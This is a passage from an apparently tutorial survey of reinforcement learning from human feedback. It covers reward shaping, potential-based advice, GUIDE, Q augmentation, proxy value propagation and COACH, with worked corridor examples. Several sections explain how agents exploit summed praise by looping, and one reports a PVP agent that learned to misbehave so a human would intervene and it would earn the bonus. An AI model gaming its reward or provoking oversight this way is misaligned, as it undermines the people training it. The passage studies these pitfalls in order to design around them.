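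Ho and colleagues wrote down a model of each learner. One maximises the discounted sum of feedback, as Q-learning does. The other treats feedback as evidence about the policy that the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here π* is the target policy and fᵢ is the feedback for the i-th step. This is close to the Advise formula, except that it compares whole policies instead of evaluating one action at a time.

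The two models make the same predictions in simple tasks, such as teaching an animal to press a lever once. Their predictions differ when feedback contains a positive reward cycle, which is a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Someone who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating such cycles, or remove them once the learner starts repeating them, but someone who is signalling which steps are correct has no reason to do either.

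In the first set of experiments, people gave feedback on single actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they taught one dog whose behaviour was programmed to improve. The third set used real learning algorithms, so that people could see the effect of their teaching and adapt. Some of these algorithms maximised the feedback, while others interpreted it as a signal. In all three sets, people showed a strong bias towards using feedback as communication.

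This is in slight tension with the finding that Sophie's players adjusted to their learner. People may well adjust how often and how generously they give feedback without changing what they mean by it. Either way, adding βH to R distorts the feedback of a trainer who is labelling actions. She means "Right is correct in B", but the sum turns this into a reward that the agent can collect each time it returns to B.

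### A bonus that always cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of reward shaping can never create such a loop. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this bonus to the reward for a step from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F to the reward R does not change which policies are optimal, for any bounded potentials that equal 0 in states that end the episode.

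The proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent through any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. If the agent goes on forever, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. If the episode ends, the last term is zero because the final state has potential 0. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), no matter what the agent does after leaving s₀, and for every policy

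Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value under the shaped reward. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

To check this in the corridor, let Φ be 0, 3 and 6 for A, B and C, and 0 for G.

| Step | Bonus F | R + F |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +2.7 | 2.7 |
| B to C | +2.4 | 2.4 |
| C to G | −6 | 4 |
| C to B | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| B to A | −3 | −3 |

One trip round the loop from B now earns 2.4 − 0.9 × 3.3 = −0.57, and going round forever earns −3, which equals −Φ(B). Walking from B to the goal earns 2.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 6, which is the old value of 9 minus the same 3. The bonus for entering the goal is negative because it takes back the bonuses the agent received on the way. Entering is still the better choice in C, since it earns 4 and stepping Left is worth only 2.1.

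The bonuses still speed up learning, because the agent gets some information from almost every step. A greedy Q-learning agent with α = 1 that breaks ties at random takes 6 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, half as many as without shaping. Better potentials help more. With the optimal values 8.1, 9 and 10 as potentials, R + F is 0 for every step Right and negative for every step Left. For Left in B, R + F is 7.29 − 9 = −1.71, which is the advantage of that step for an agent that otherwise always goes Right. The agent can then learn the best move in each cell from a single step there.

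Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. A bad potential can still make the agent take much longer to find that policy.

### Why comments on actions don't fit

No set of potentials can reproduce the feedback of the trainer with two keys in the corridor, because potentials are assigned to states and she rates actions. If Left in A earns 0, then 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) = 0, so Φ(A) must be 0. Right in A should earn 3, which requires Φ(B) = 3.33. But if Right in B also earns 3 and Left in C earns 0, Φ(B) must be −15.8, which contradicts the earlier value.

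The designer could ask the trainer to rate cells instead, but this may throw away the most useful part of her knowledge. In the Bowling experiments by Xiao and colleagues, labels on actions alone worked almost as well as labels on actions and states together, whereas labels on states alone were not enough for a high score. (They added the state labels as plain bonuses, so this isn't a direct test of potentials.)

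Wiewiora and colleagues extended the theorem to actions in 2003. The potential becomes Φ(s,a), and the bonus is γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the next action. The sum cancels as before, except for −Φ(s,a). This term differs between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Suppose Φ is 3 for Right in B and 0 for Left. The optimal values there are 9 and 7.29, so the agent learns 6 for Right and 7.29 for Left. If it chose the action with the higher learned value, advice in favour of Right would make it go Left.

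This still requires potentials, and what the trainer provides is a number for each move. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the agent could learn suitable potentials from those numbers. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), learns Φ with a second SARSA update in which the reward is the trainer's signal with its sign reversed:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + α [ −H + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

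When this settles, the term in brackets is zero on average, so γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = H. The shaping bonus then equals the advice, even though it has the form of a potential difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only had to add back the initial potential Φ₀. If all potentials started at zero, there would be nothing to add back, and any advice would be safe.

Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in this argument. For an agent in state s at time t, the future bonuses sum to −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the current potential. Adding back the initial potential is therefore correct only for the first state-action pair the agent visits. An agent that adds back nothing ends up maximising R + H, with the same loops as before. The problem did not show up in the original experiments because they used only good advice.

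Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of four cells, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The DPBA agent failed to find the optimal policy, even when they made it explore more. An agent that added back Φₜ did find it. But when the advice was good, this corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice pushes Φ below zero, and Φ keeps falling during training. The agent has learned its values with earlier, less negative potentials, so adding the latest one makes the advised action look worse than it should.

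Their own solution is to leave the reward alone. Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) learns Q from R only and learns Φ from the advice separately, with the DPBA update. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

The minus sign cancels the reversal in the update. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner, and the trainer can't affect what it finally learns. PIES found the optimal policy despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than plain SARSA on a 20 × 20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

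An agent with weight ξ chooses as if its reward were R + ξH, so PIES can also get caught in a loop at first. In the corridor with h = 3, the loop stops being the best choice once ξ falls below 0.89. Because ξ only falls when an episode ends, the designer needs a limit on episode length. The designer also must choose how quickly ξ falls, and the right speed depends on how good the advice is. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results by phasing out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but nobody knows in advance which speed suits a real trainer's advice.

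### Fifty trainers and a plain sum

Despite these problems, recent work has gone back to simply adding the feedback to the reward. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who had no experience with the tasks or the algorithm. Each person watched an agent learn and moved a mouse over a window to score it continuously from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). The system shifted the scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then added them to the environmental reward with a weight of 1. The agent learned with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions.

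One task was a version of Atari Bowling. In the other two, the agent had to find a treasure in a maze or catch a fleeing opponent. The agent saw only the parts of the maze it had explored, received 10 points for success and lost 1 point per step. People gave feedback for ten minutes while a neural network learned to predict their scores. The network then provided the feedback for another ten minutes.

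In Bowling, all methods performed about equally. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's without human feedback, and GUIDE matched DDPG's success rate in half the training time. When results were averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER, which learns from human feedback alone, by up to 40 points. Part of the benefit came from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, the guided agents were uncovering the maze faster than the unguided ones, which caught up later.

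Adding the trainer's scores to the reward was fairly safe in the mazes, because each step carried a penalty of 1 and the scores never exceeded +1. An agent that walked in circles could at best break even, however much its trainer praised it. The corridor has no step penalty, so this limit doesn't apply there.

If adding human feedback to the reward makes the wrong behavior score best, replacing the trainer with a network that predicts her feedback makes the problem worse. When the trainer in the corridor gets bored and leaves, her +3 disappears and the goal becomes the best choice again. A network that has learned to predict the +3 will keep adding it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues checked their network by plotting its predictions on new runs. The predictions looked sensible, but the plots don't show how much of the later improvement came from the network and how much from the environmental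 reward.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tried to improve this second phase using the scores that the same 50 people had already given. The scores suggest that trainers' standards do drift, because people often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. A network that learns to predict the raw scores has to average over these changes. Scores given close together are easier to compare, so Ji and Chen took windows of ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and turned each window into 45 pairwise comparisons. If two scores differed by less than 5% of the range, they counted as a tie. They then fitted a reward model r with the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes a clip more likely to win the larger its reward is:

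P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

In a second version, all 50 people's models voted on each pair of clips, and a final model learned from the averaged votes.

Agents trained with these models for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. When the feedback came from the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, models based on one person's comparisons beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding the treasure. The voting version did best throughout, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward function written by experts. Nobody gave new feedback, so the gain came from using the same presses better.

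Adding the same constant to r₁ and r₂ leaves the formula unchanged, so comparisons can't determine that constant. When the model's output is part of a sum, in a task with an end, the constant can change the best policy. If the output is 1.2 points too high for every step in the corridor, wandering forever is worth 12 points, more than the 11.2 for entering the goal from C. Anyone who adds such a model to R therefore has to set its zero point by other means.

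### When the objective should change

Potential-based shaping and PIES both keep the trainer's feedback from changing the policy the agent finally learns, which is a drawback when R leaves something out, such as the vase in C. Suppose a second route from B to the goal avoids the vase but takes one step longer. By R alone, the route through C is worth 9 and the detour 8.1. If the trainer presses −1 whenever the agent enters C and β is 1, the route through C drops to 8 and the agent takes the detour. With potential-based shaping, no press of any size could have this effect in the long run, because the theorem guarantees that the agent eventually returns to the route through C.

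A designer who wants the trainer to influence what the agent aims for should use R + βH, keep the human term permanently and choose β carefully, since it now determines how much delay the agent will accept to avoid breaking a vase. The trainer's task also has to change, because the agent adds up the feedback over time. It can safely add up penalties for breaking things, which work like any other penalty in R. Praise for each step in the right direction is advice about how to reach the goal, and adding it up causes the agent to loop. Trainers who tend to use feedback to communicate will need clear instructions to penalize damage and withhold praise for progress.

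The experiments with GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE show that adding human scores to the reward can help an agent do better at the original task. Both judged the agents by pins knocked down, treasures found and opponents caught, all of which R already measured. The experiments did not test whether the agents also learned to respect something that only the trainers cared about.

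## How can the signal enter policy evaluation?

A step Right in B earns nothing itself, so when the trainer presses +1 for it, she is judging where it leads. Knox and Stone therefore regard human reward as closer to an action value than to the reward in an MDP (*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, 2012). If they are right, the agent should use her signal in its estimates of Q, without changing R.

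An agent that treats a value as a reward counts future rewards more than once. Suppose the trainer reports the exact optimal values, and the agent adds them up as rewards. Walking from A to the goal then earns 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, three times its true value. Going back and forth between B and C earns 9 for each step Right and 8.1 for each step Left, a discounted total of 85.7 from B. Going to the goal from B earns only 18, so the agent stays away from the goal even when the feedback is perfect.

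TAMER solves this problem by setting γ to 0, an idea Najar and Chetouani trace to early work by Dorigo and Colombetti. The methods in this section keep the high γ that R needs and bring the trainer's judgement directly into the values.

### Starting from the trainer's values

The simplest method is to fill the Q-table with βĤ before the agent starts learning from R. In the earlier TAMER example, the trainer's feedback produced a model with −0.5 for Left and 0 for Right in every cell. A greedy agent that starts from these values reaches the goal in 3 steps, instead of wandering for an average of 12.

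Bad advice can delay the agent for a long time. Suppose Ĥ is mistakenly +1 for Left in C and 0 everywhere else. With β = 1 and α = 1, a Q-learning agent that steps from B into C raises the value of Right in B to 0.9. It then turns back, because Left looks best in C, and lowers the value of Left in C to 0.81. The next step Right lowers the value of Right in B to 0.73. Both values keep shrinking but never reach 0, the value of Right in C, so a greedy agent never enters the goal. A single random step Right in C raises the value of that action to 10 and breaks the loop. If the agent keeps exploring, tabular Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any initial values, so the mistake can't affect the final policy.

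### Adding the model to every value

Q augmentation keeps Ĥ outside the table and adds it whenever the agent uses a value:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)

Knox and Stone had earlier tested eight ways of combining Ĥ with SARSA(λ), and this was one of the four that largely worked. The agent chooses its actions by Q′ and also uses Q′ in the TD error:

δ = r + γQ′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a)

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

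Ĥ never leaves the formula, so the trainer's influence looks permanent. With an exact table and a fixed Ĥ, however, it cancels. Adding βĤ(s,a) to both sides of the second line gives

Q′(s,a) ← Q′(s,a) + αδ

This is the ordinary SARSA update for Q′, and Ĥ no longer appears in it. Q′ therefore obeys the usual Bellman equation and settles at the true value, while the table settles at the true value minus βĤ. If β is 1 and the trainer mistakenly praises Left in C with +1, Q′ settles at 8.1 and the table at 7.1. If she praises it with +3, the table settles at 5.1, but Q′ still settles at 8.1, below the 10 for Right.

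The trainer affects only the initial values of Q′. If the table starts at zero, Q′ starts at βĤ, so an agent using Q augmentation behaves exactly like one whose table starts at βĤ.

### Potentials are starting values too

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves a similar result for potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It compares two Q-learning agents that have the same experience. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping bonus, while the other starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonus.

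Let ΔQ be the total change in an entry since the start, which is zero for both agents at first. If the changes have been equal so far, the next TD error of the first agent is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′[Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

The second agent's table already contains the same potentials. Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum, which gives the same expression. By induction, the two agents always make equal changes to their estimates. With the earlier potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and with α = 1, a first step from B to C raises the shaped agent's estimate from 0 to 2.4 and the other agent's from 3 to 5.4.

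The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore have identical action probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between values, such as greedy or ε-greedy. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and eligibility traces, and recommends simply setting the initial values when the states are discrete.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the proof gives both agents the same sequence of experience. For tabular agents, this condition is less strict than it sounds. Both agents choose each action with the same probability at every step, so any sequence is as likely for one as for the other. The objection is stronger for neural networks.

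The version of shaping with potentials for actions, which the previous section described, is called look-ahead advice. As Knox and Stone point out, it is equivalent to Q augmentation if Ĥ serves as the potential, again with finitely many states and actions and a choice rule that depends only on differences. Its TD error is

r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

When Φ = βĤ, this is the same δ as in Q augmentation, which is why the values in the earlier example's table also settled at the true value minus the potential.

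Starting values also affect how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose values start too low may need exponential time to find a goal, whereas high starting values keep the time polynomial in deterministic tasks. When an estimate starts too high, each step that turns out worse than estimated lowers it, so the agent moves on to something it hasn't tried.

The best initial value can still be slightly low when the potentials are very good. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the case where the potentials equal the optimal values. A step Right in the corridor then earns 0, so if the table starts at 0, Right stays tied with the untried Left. If the table starts at −0.5, the first step Right raises that action's value above Left's and settles the choice.

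### When the influence doesn't cancel

The cancellation depends on a fixed Ĥ, so withdrawing correct praise works like a punishment. Suppose the trainer correctly praises Right in C with +3 and the table has settled at 7, which gives a sum of 10. She then stops praising the step because the agent always gets it right, and Ĥ drops to 0. The sum falls to 7, below the 8.1 for Left, so the agent chooses Left in C until its estimates have fallen far enough for it to try Right again.

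Lowering β has the same effect, because the table still contains the old −βĤ. Najar and Chetouani say that β decays in Q augmentation, but Knox and Stone kept it constant for that method and reduced it only for their other three. The derivation supports keeping β constant, or at least reducing it slowly enough for the table's values to adjust.

The values must also be exact. Suppose the agent can store only one number for Left, shared by all three cells. The true values are 7.29, 7.29 and 8.1, so with equal visits to each cell it learns their average, 7.56. If the trainer then mistakenly praises Left in C with +1, cancelling the praise would require a value of 7.1 in C and 7.29 in the other two cells, but the single stored number settles at their average, 7.23. Adding the praise gives 8.23 in C, which is 0.67 above the original 7.56, so two thirds of the mistaken praise remains permanently.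 A neural network is more flexible, but it also shares parameters between states.

When a network estimates the Q-values, initializing them to βĤ is no longer equivalent to adding βĤ at every step. Training on one part of the task changes the estimates elsewhere, so the agent may lose advice about a state before reaching it. Q augmentation preserves the advice because Ĥ stays outside the network.

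Another option is to give Ĥ to the value function as an input and let the agent learn how much weight to give it. Suppose Ĥ is +1 for Right and 0 for Left in every cell, and the value estimate is u × Ĥ, with the weight u starting at 0. The advice has no effect until the agent first reaches the goal. With α = 0.5, the 10 points then raise u to 5, and the estimate for Right becomes 5 in all three cells at once. If the trainer were consistently wrong, the agent would learn a negative weight. With an exact table, this input would add nothing, since the table can already represent any values.

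The trainer's numbers must also be on roughly the same scale as the agent's. Najar and Chetouani describe a system by Kuhlmann and colleagues in which written rules raised or lowered the agent's action values by a constant. Maclin and colleagues instead turned rules into constraints such as Q ≥ 1, and later into preferences for one action over another. With preferences, a person can say that Right is better than Left in C without knowing that the values are 10 and 8.1.

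### Values from a person who takes over

If the trainer can take the controls, she shows the agent a better action as well as rejecting its own. Proxy value propagation (PVP), which first appeared in 2023, turns each takeover into two labels. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train the network to give the person's action aₕ a value of +1 and the agent's overridden action aₙ a value of −1:

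(Q(s,aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s,aₙ) + 1)²

A second loss applies the Q-learning update to all recorded steps, but leaves out the reward:

(Q(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′))²

Suppose the agent in the corridor is about to go Left in C and the person moves it Right instead. If the network fits the labels exactly, Right in C has a value of 1 and Left has a value of −1. The second loss then gives Right a value of 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A. One correction has produced the correct ranking throughout the corridor, even though the agent has never seen R.

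Peng and colleagues don't use the labels as rewards because a Q-learning update requires the state that an action led to, and the agent never carried out the action that the person overrode. The −1 therefore can't be used in an update, which leaves only the +1 for human actions. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave so that the person would take over and it would receive the +1.

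The PVP experiments mainly involved driving, with people using a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the agents were tested on roads not used in training. SAC and TD3, two standard actor-critic methods, learned from the simulator's reward. HG-DAgger and IWR imitate the person's actions.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
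| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| TD3 | none | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 46.5% |
| PVP without the Q-learning loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| PVP with the reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 75.5% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 85.7% |

PVP agents crashed about 77 times during training, compared with 1,740 times for TD3. In a second simulator, CARLA, PVP succeeded in 73% of tests after 24,000 steps, while TD3 succeeded in none after a million. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes, with 1,200 steps under human control.

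The human-in-the-loop variants and baselines seem to have had one run each. Still, chance can't easily explain the drop from 85.7% to 22% when the Q-learning loss is removed, so spreading the labels to other states probably matters a lot. Adding the reward also lowered success in CARLA, from 73% to 47%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Mismatched scales may also be a reason, since with the reward added, Right in C would have a label of 1 and a Q-learning target of 10, and the network can't fit both.

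*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applied the method to real robots and added a loss that makes the policy imitate the person's actions. Training a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot took up to 15 minutes each, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. In one task, travelling along a corridor using camera images, the trained robot passed static obstacles in 85% of 20 trials and moving people in 90%. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human data did so in 50% and 45%. Without a comparison with the original PVP on these robots, it isn't clear how much the new loss contributed.

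*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) extends PVP for autonomous driving. Its network predicts a distribution of returns for each action. The labels push this distribution towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's, and the distribution's spread estimates how confident the policy is.

### Keeping the bonus from spreading backwards

PVP assumes that the person always pays attention and demonstrates good actions. It can also go wrong if she takes over late. Suppose the agent turns back in C, and she takes over only once it is in B, moves it Right and lets go. Right in B gets a label of +1, and the Q-learning loss then raises the value of Left in C, the mistaken action, to about 0.9. Right in C stays at 0, because entering G ends the episode and the agent never receives the 10 points. The agent therefore learns to turn back and be corrected, and it will keep doing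 so until she overrides it in C.

People often take over late. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks for about 200,000 steps. The robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. People tended to take over after the robot had made no progress for a while. Their corrections were also often worse than the actions the robot eventually learned.

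Their method gives the agent a bonus b for each step the person takes, and keeps two value functions. The task critic learns from R alone. The optimistic critic includes the bonus, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

Q_task(s,a) = r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

Q_opt(s,a) = r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The bonus b applies only to steps under human control, and the policy follows Q_opt. Suppose the person always takes over in B and moves the agent Right, with b = 3. With a single critic, the agent falls into the same loop as with praise of +3, because turning back in C is worth 14.2 and entering the goal is worth only 10. With two critics, only Right in B gets the bonus, which raises its value from 9 to 12. In C, Left and Right keep their correct values of 8.1 and 10.

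A bad correction can still mislead the agent briefly. If the person moves it Left in C, Q_opt for that step is 11.1, which beats the 10 for Right. When the agent repeats the step unaided, it gets no bonus, so the average over the two tries falls to 9.6 and Right is again the better choice.

In simulation, with an artificial supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. As the bonus grew, success fell with one critic but stayed stable with two. Their method also beat PVP in these simulations, although the supervisor was designed to intervene late and imperfectly, which PVP's assumptions rule out. In tests with four people and two simulated tasks, their method outperformed all the methods they compared it with. On a real robot arm, success was 10–50% higher than with the alternatives, but only one person supervised the training.

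*ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from interventions, also found that results depend on how far back the signal reaches. In a task where the robot erases a whiteboard, success was 80% with a critic lookahead of 16 steps and 65% with 50 steps. Moving the penalty for needing help to the start of the takeover lowered success further, to 50%. The first moments of a takeover mostly show the person adjusting to the robot's position, and the critic then wrongly treats these movements as part of the recovery. The result comes from only one task.

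A takeover therefore carries two kinds of information, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) gives each its own value function. One uses the behaviour just before a takeover to learn when people intervene. The other learns how people correct the robot, by ranking the corrected motion above the one it had planned.

### Estimating what people will think of a policy

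A designer may also want to keep the human return separate to measure it. For example, a hospital would like to know how patients will rate a new policy before trying it on them. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from data that other policies collected. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to people's assessments. The paper's model is an MDP with two rewards at each step, the usual R and a random human reward. The human rewards are hidden, and the data contain only their discounted sum at the end of each episode.

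Importance sampling, a standard estimator, weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the corridor, a coin-flipping agent in A goes straight to the goal in one run out of eight. A policy that always goes Right does so every time, so the direct runs get a weight of 8 and all others get 0. If people rate the direct runs 7 out of 10, the estimate is about 8 × 7 / 8 = 7. But it uses only an eighth of the data, and this fraction quickly becomes tiny as tasks get longer.

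Estimates vary less if the reward for each step is known, because each reward can then be weighted using only the choices made up to that point. Gao and colleagues therefore reconstruct the hidden human rewards. The discounted rewards must add up to the final rating, but many sets of rewards meet this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a human return of 8.1 for walking from A to the goal could come from rewards of 0, 0 and 10, or from about 2.99 for every step. To choose between them, the method trains a neural network to learn a compact description of the task and favours similar rewards for steps with similar descriptions.

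One experiment involved four people with Parkinson's disease, whose implants adjusted the electrical stimulation of their brains. The environmental reward penalised abnormal brain activity and strong stimulation. Half of the human return came from the patient's satisfaction rating, and the rest from measured grasp speed and tremor. Each patient tried six policies, and the linear correlation between the two returns was negative for every patient, ranging from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to one return consisting of penalties and the other of positive numbers. But subtracting a constant from every return can make positive numbers negative without changing the correlation. Taken at face value, the correlations mean that policies that did better by the environmental reward tended to do worse for the patients, though six policies per patient are too few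 to be sure.

The reconstructed rewards gave more accurate estimates of the human return than two simpler approaches, which put the whole rating on the last step or used R for the earlier steps. The second experiment used data from 1,288 students working with a tutoring program that decided whether they should solve each problem alone, get hints or see the solution. Here the "human return" was the improvement in their exam grades, not an opinion. With importance sampling, the estimated ranking of four new policies had a correlation of 0.8 with the true ranking, compared with 0.4 and 0.47 for the simpler approaches. But the method was no better at identifying the best policy, which a designer needs to know when choosing one to deploy.

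## How can the signal enter policy improvement?

An actor-critic agent uses the TD error to make its last action more or less likely. A trainer's feedback could do this directly, without first being converted into a reward or a value. But the TD error estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does. TAMER assumes that a trainer's judgement of a step doesn't depend on the agent's usual behaviour. If real trainers do judge a step against the agent's past behaviour, their feedback resembles an advantage and should be used in the policy improvement step.

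### The same step, praised and punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told participants beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise and treats).

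The dog wasn't really learning. It behaved as described for two episodes, and in the third every dog took the alright detour. The first step of that episode was therefore the same for everyone, and only the dog's behavior in the earlier episodes differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

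People tended to praise the step if the dog had been performing badly and to criticise it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves. Tiredness could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why people would switch from praise to criticism.

The advantage fits these numbers only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet it received the harshest feedback (though not reliably harsher than the good dog's). Participants may have compared the detour with the shortest route, or lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

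### Replacing the advantage with a press

In the corridor, the advantage of Right in C is 2.64 for an agent that chooses by coin flip, 0.23 for one that goes Right nine times out of ten in every cell, and 0 for one that always goes Right. A trainer who praises improvement therefore praises the step strongly at first, then less as the agent learns, and finally stops. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that advantages also capture trainers' habits of giving stronger feedback for larger improvements and of praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punishing it later.

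Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the trainer's feedback as if it were the advantage. The update follows from the policy gradient theorem. Let θ be the policy's parameters, such as its preferences for each action, and let ρ be its expected return from the start. Then

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

where d(s) is how often the policy visits s, with later visits discounted. A learning agent can't try every action in every state, so it uses the actions it happens to take. It takes action a with probability π(a|s), so it has to divide by that probability to avoid counting common actions too heavily. Since ∇π/π is the gradient of log π, each step contributes

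Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and anything that multiplies all of them equally cancels. Q − V is the advantage, and COACH puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(a|s)

Suppose the coin-flipping agent goes Right in C, the trainer reports 2.64, and α is 0.5. For a softmax policy, which turns preferences into probabilities, the gradient is +0.5 for the preference for Right and −0.5 for the preference for Left. The update raises the preference for Right by 0.66 and lowers the preference for Left by the same amount, so the probability of Right goes from 50% to 79%.

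COACH converges to a local maximum of the expected return if the feedback equals the exact advantage and the learning rate is suitable. It needs neither a critic nor an environmental reward because the trainer does all the evaluation. She has to watch the agent to learn how it currently behaves, and revise her judgement as its behaviour changes. If the agent can only choose Left or Right and she praises both equally, the updates cancel on average and the agent learns nothing. When she gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change, so she can stop once the agent does well.

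### Two minutes per behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback of +1, −1 or +4 with buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm matched each press with the action the robot had taken six steps, or 0.2 seconds, earlier.

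It also kept eligibility traces, so a button press affected earlier actions as well as the latest one. For the +1 and −1 buttons, an action's share of the credit halved about every half second. For the +4 button, it took almost four minutes to halve, so one press could reward nearly everything the robot had done in a session.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. The other two were built from parts. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, for example, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. Animal trainers call this technique lure training.

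TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the other two, partly because it lost behaviour it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. When she later praised it once for staying still, it drove off. TAMER treats each response as the correct value for an action, so a weak reward can lower a high prediction. If it predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving, a single +1 with α = 0.5 lowers the 5 to 3, and driving then has the higher prediction. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

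The study was a demonstration that reported no performance scores, and the only trainer was one of the researchers. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, so the convergence argument does not exactly apply to it.

### If the feedback isn't an advantage

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* examines what COACH learns when trainers report something other than the advantage. The original algorithm doesn't discount later feedback, so it behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1. Suppose one path gives a reward of 10 immediately and another gives 4 now and 10 on the next step. At γ = 0.5, the first path is better because it is worth 10 and the second is worth 9, but COACH learns to take the second because its undiscounted total is 14.

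The paper's variant, E-COACH, corrects this by multiplying feedback at step t by γᵗ. It also keeps the full sum of gradients since the start of the episode, without letting it fade:

e ← e + ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

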